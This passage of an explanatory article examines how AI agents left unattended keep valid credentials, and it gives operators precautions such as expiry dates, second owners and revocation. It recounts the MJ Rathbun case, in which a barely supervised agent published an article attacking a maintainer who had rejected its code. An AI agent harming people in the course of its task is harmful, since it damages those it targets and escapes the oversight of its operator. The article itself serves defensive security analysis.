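The model companies' rules leave the largest gap. A prepaid customer whose credit runs out owes little or nothing, so there may be no unpaid debt to cause the account's closure. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's billing instructions give a time after which the company closes an empty account or ends its keys. In the constructed case, the model key could still be valid years after the agent's last successful request.

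### Why disuse rules miss a running agent

The shop's agent uploads its results to GitHub every day, and each upload restarts the one-year period after which GitHub revokes an unused token. GitHub can't tell from these uploads whether anybody still wants the results.

Even a 30-day inactivity limit would never end a token that a program uses daily, though it would end many tokens that people use only a few times a year. The model key is even less likely to reach such a limit, because OpenClaw's checklist makes the software use it every half hour, even when there is no work. An expiry date would end the key regardless of use.

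Once the agent stops, rules that revoke unused credentials begin to apply. In the constructed case without top-up, the agent's last upload is on day 50, so GitHub revokes the token after a year without use, on about day 415. If an ordinary backup script on the same server also used the token, that year would start only when the server stopped.

An idle model key can outlast a running agent because it costs nothing to keep. The agent needs $4 a day and a monthly server payment, and any of those payments could fail or lead somebody to ask questions. Crusher.dev's GitHub App key and the nearly free AWS accounts that Truffle Security found behind leaked keys survived in a similar way. Mascellino reports that the Crusher.dev key was still valid three years after work on the project stopped.

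### What is known about abandoned agents

The best documented case of a barely supervised agent is MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw and offered code changes to scientific software projects. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected one of its changes, and the agent published an article attacking him. Its anonymous operator later came forward. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog The Shamblog, reprints the operator's account.

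The operator had set up the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and used models from several companies. The operator wrote that it was an experiment, supervised day to day with replies of five to ten words. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, without explaining why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

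Nobody can verify this account, and Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the article without instructions at only 75%. The operator was still answering the agent's messages, so the agent was neglected, not abandoned. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes the same set-up. The agent stopped posting on GitHub, but that doesn't show whether the operator revoked any of its keys.

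The number of unattended agents is unknown. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. Many of them could be forgotten, but registrations are a poor measure of running agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Surveys cover companies rather than private operators. For the most relevant one, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes cloud security research, questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had a formal process for retiring AI agents (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

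A company without a formal process may still revoke an agent's keys when it stops using the agent, so the share that retires agents properly may differ from 21%. The announcement says that many agents remain long after their intended use and keep their credentials, but not how many or for how long.

The 82% in the headline is the share of respondents whose organisations had, in the past year, discovered an agent they hadn't known about. They could deal with the agent once they had found it, so the figure doesn't show that 82% have unknown agents running now. The alliance contrasts it with the 68% who felt confident that they could see their agents, but some of them may have felt confident because they had just searched for agents.

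Three more of the alliance's surveys, each with a connection to a company that sells related products, point the same way:

- A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation rotated its agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which the identity company Aembit hosts. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, of 228 professionals in January 2026, and reports that responsibility for agents' access was split between teams.
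- In a survey of 285 professionals that the identity company Strata commissioned, 23% had an organisation-wide strategy for managing agents' identities.
- In a survey for Oasis Security, 78% had no policies for creating identities for AI systems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026). SecurityBrief US adds that 24% took more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential after a possible leak.

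Okta, which also sells identity software, reports more encouraging results in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* survey. On average, 26% of organisations could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and only 5% couldn't identify or stop a misbehaving AI system. But fast revocation only helps once somebody decides to stop an agent, and nobody makes that decision for an abandoned one.

None of these surveys measured how long credentials lasted after an agent fell out of use. A company could find out by comparing the date each of its agents last did useful work with the date somebody revoked its keys. Private operators like the shop's developer are even harder to study, because they have no security department to answer a questionnaire.

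Machine accounts were a known problem before AI agents became common. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security mistakes, put "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks from non-human identities, meaning accounts and keys that belong to programs. Astrix, a company that sells protection for such accounts, says in its *OWASP NHI Top 10* that the entry covers credentials that organisations fail to disable when they no longer need them. This typically happens when an application goes out of use, an employee leaves, or a manager is no longer responsible for the credentials.

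The constructed agent fits two of these descriptions, since its purpose has lapsed and the only person responsible has moved on. GitGuardian writes that, more often than not, access keys and service accounts stay active longer than they should, and that machine accounts can outnumber human ones by 100 to one. OWASP's ranking reflects how serious it considers the risk, not how many machine accounts organisations leave behind.

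### What tends to stop unattended accounts

Probably not many agents would run alone for two years, because hosting companies watch for fraud and misuse, and nobody would answer their checks on an unattended account. For example, AWS sometimes suspends an account that owes nothing and emails the owner for more information. A customer who reads the email can resolve this in a day, but the shop's developer wouldn't reply, and AWS would probably close the account. Hetzner locks new customers' servers sooner after a missed payment, to prevent abuse and fraud.

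Spending limits also apply without any action by the operator. New OpenAI customers start with prepaid billing, and the company caps both the credit an account can hold and the amount it can use each month. If a fault made the agent send thousands of requests an hour, it would reach one of these limits or empty the balance well before day 50.

Forced changes may be the most reliable check, because they affect well-behaved agents too. GitHub's removal of classic npm tokens and Gemini's refusal of unrestricted Google keys would each have stopped a program that depended on those credentials until somebody changed its settings. Model companies also withdraw old models, and an agent set to use one will receive errors. Over two years, the shop's agent would probably meet at least one such change.

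The software can also fail. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw can work for a long time but is "like a toddler that needs to be overseen". An agent that fills its disk or loses its connection after an update may never recover if nobody restarts it.

These checks probably stop most abandoned agents within weeks or months. They work less well against an agent that behaves normally and costs little. Its activity doesn't trigger fraud detection, and automatic top-up removes the limit that prepaid credit would have set. MJ Rathbun's operator also spread its work over several model companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. As far as Shambaugh's account shows, the operator shut the agent down, not one of the companies.

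Most of the checks stop the agent without ending its credentials. All three credentials stay valid if the agent's balance runs out, its model is withdrawn or its server crashes. Only closing the account or revoking a whole type of token also ends credentials.

### What an operator can arrange beforehand

The simplest precaution is to set an expiry date on each credential that allows one. If the developer had set the GitHub token to expire after 90 days, as the Department of Veterans Affairs requires of its staff, it would have stopped working by then, with or without automatic top-up.

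For AWS access, she could run the agent on a server rented from AWS and use temporary credentials instead of an access key. The agent's access would then end soon after the server shut down, but the server would keep running until somebody stopped paying for it.

She can limit the cost by turning off automatic top-up and buying only as much credit as she wants the agent to use while she is away. At $4 a day, $56 would last two weeks. If she prefers automatic top-up, a monthly limit restricts how much the company can charge her card, but OpenAI points out that this doesn't limit how fast the agent uses credit she already has.

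A second owner protects against the developer losing interest, falling ill or leaving the shop. The second owner has to know what the agent does, have a list of its credentials and be able to log in to the accounts. At Anthropic, for example, only people with an administrator or billing role can buy credit. The personal GitHub token belongs to the developer's account, but a colleague who found it in the shop's password store could submit it to GitHub for revocation.

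The companies send their warnings by email, so the contact address matters as much as the second owner. A shared mailbox that several people read is better than the developer's own. The agent's mailbox would be a poor choice because a payment warning might never reach a person. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the agents answered routine emails themselves and passed on only those that seemed unusual.

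Manual renewal shows that someone still wants the agent. When GitHub sends a reminder, the owner can generate a replacement token with the same permissions. GitHub also includes the expiry date in its API responses, so software can log a warning, but this helps only if someone reads the logs. If a program renewed the token automatically, renewal would no longer show whether anyone was still paying attention to the agent.

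The drawback is that the agent will stop if she misses a renewal. If the agent only compares prices, a stop would do the shop almost no harm, and renewing takes a few minutes every 90 days. An agent that answers customers would need longer periods between renewals or a second person to cover holidays. Buying two weeks of credit at a time also serves as a much more frequent renewal.

When she has finished with the agent, she should revoke its credentials before deleting the server, because the agent's settings may be the only complete list of what it could use. Deleting the server or cancelling a billing plan leaves the keys valid. GitHub lets her revoke all of her credentials there at once, which is useful if she no longer remembers which token she gave the agent. Doing so would also disable any other program that uses her GitHub account.
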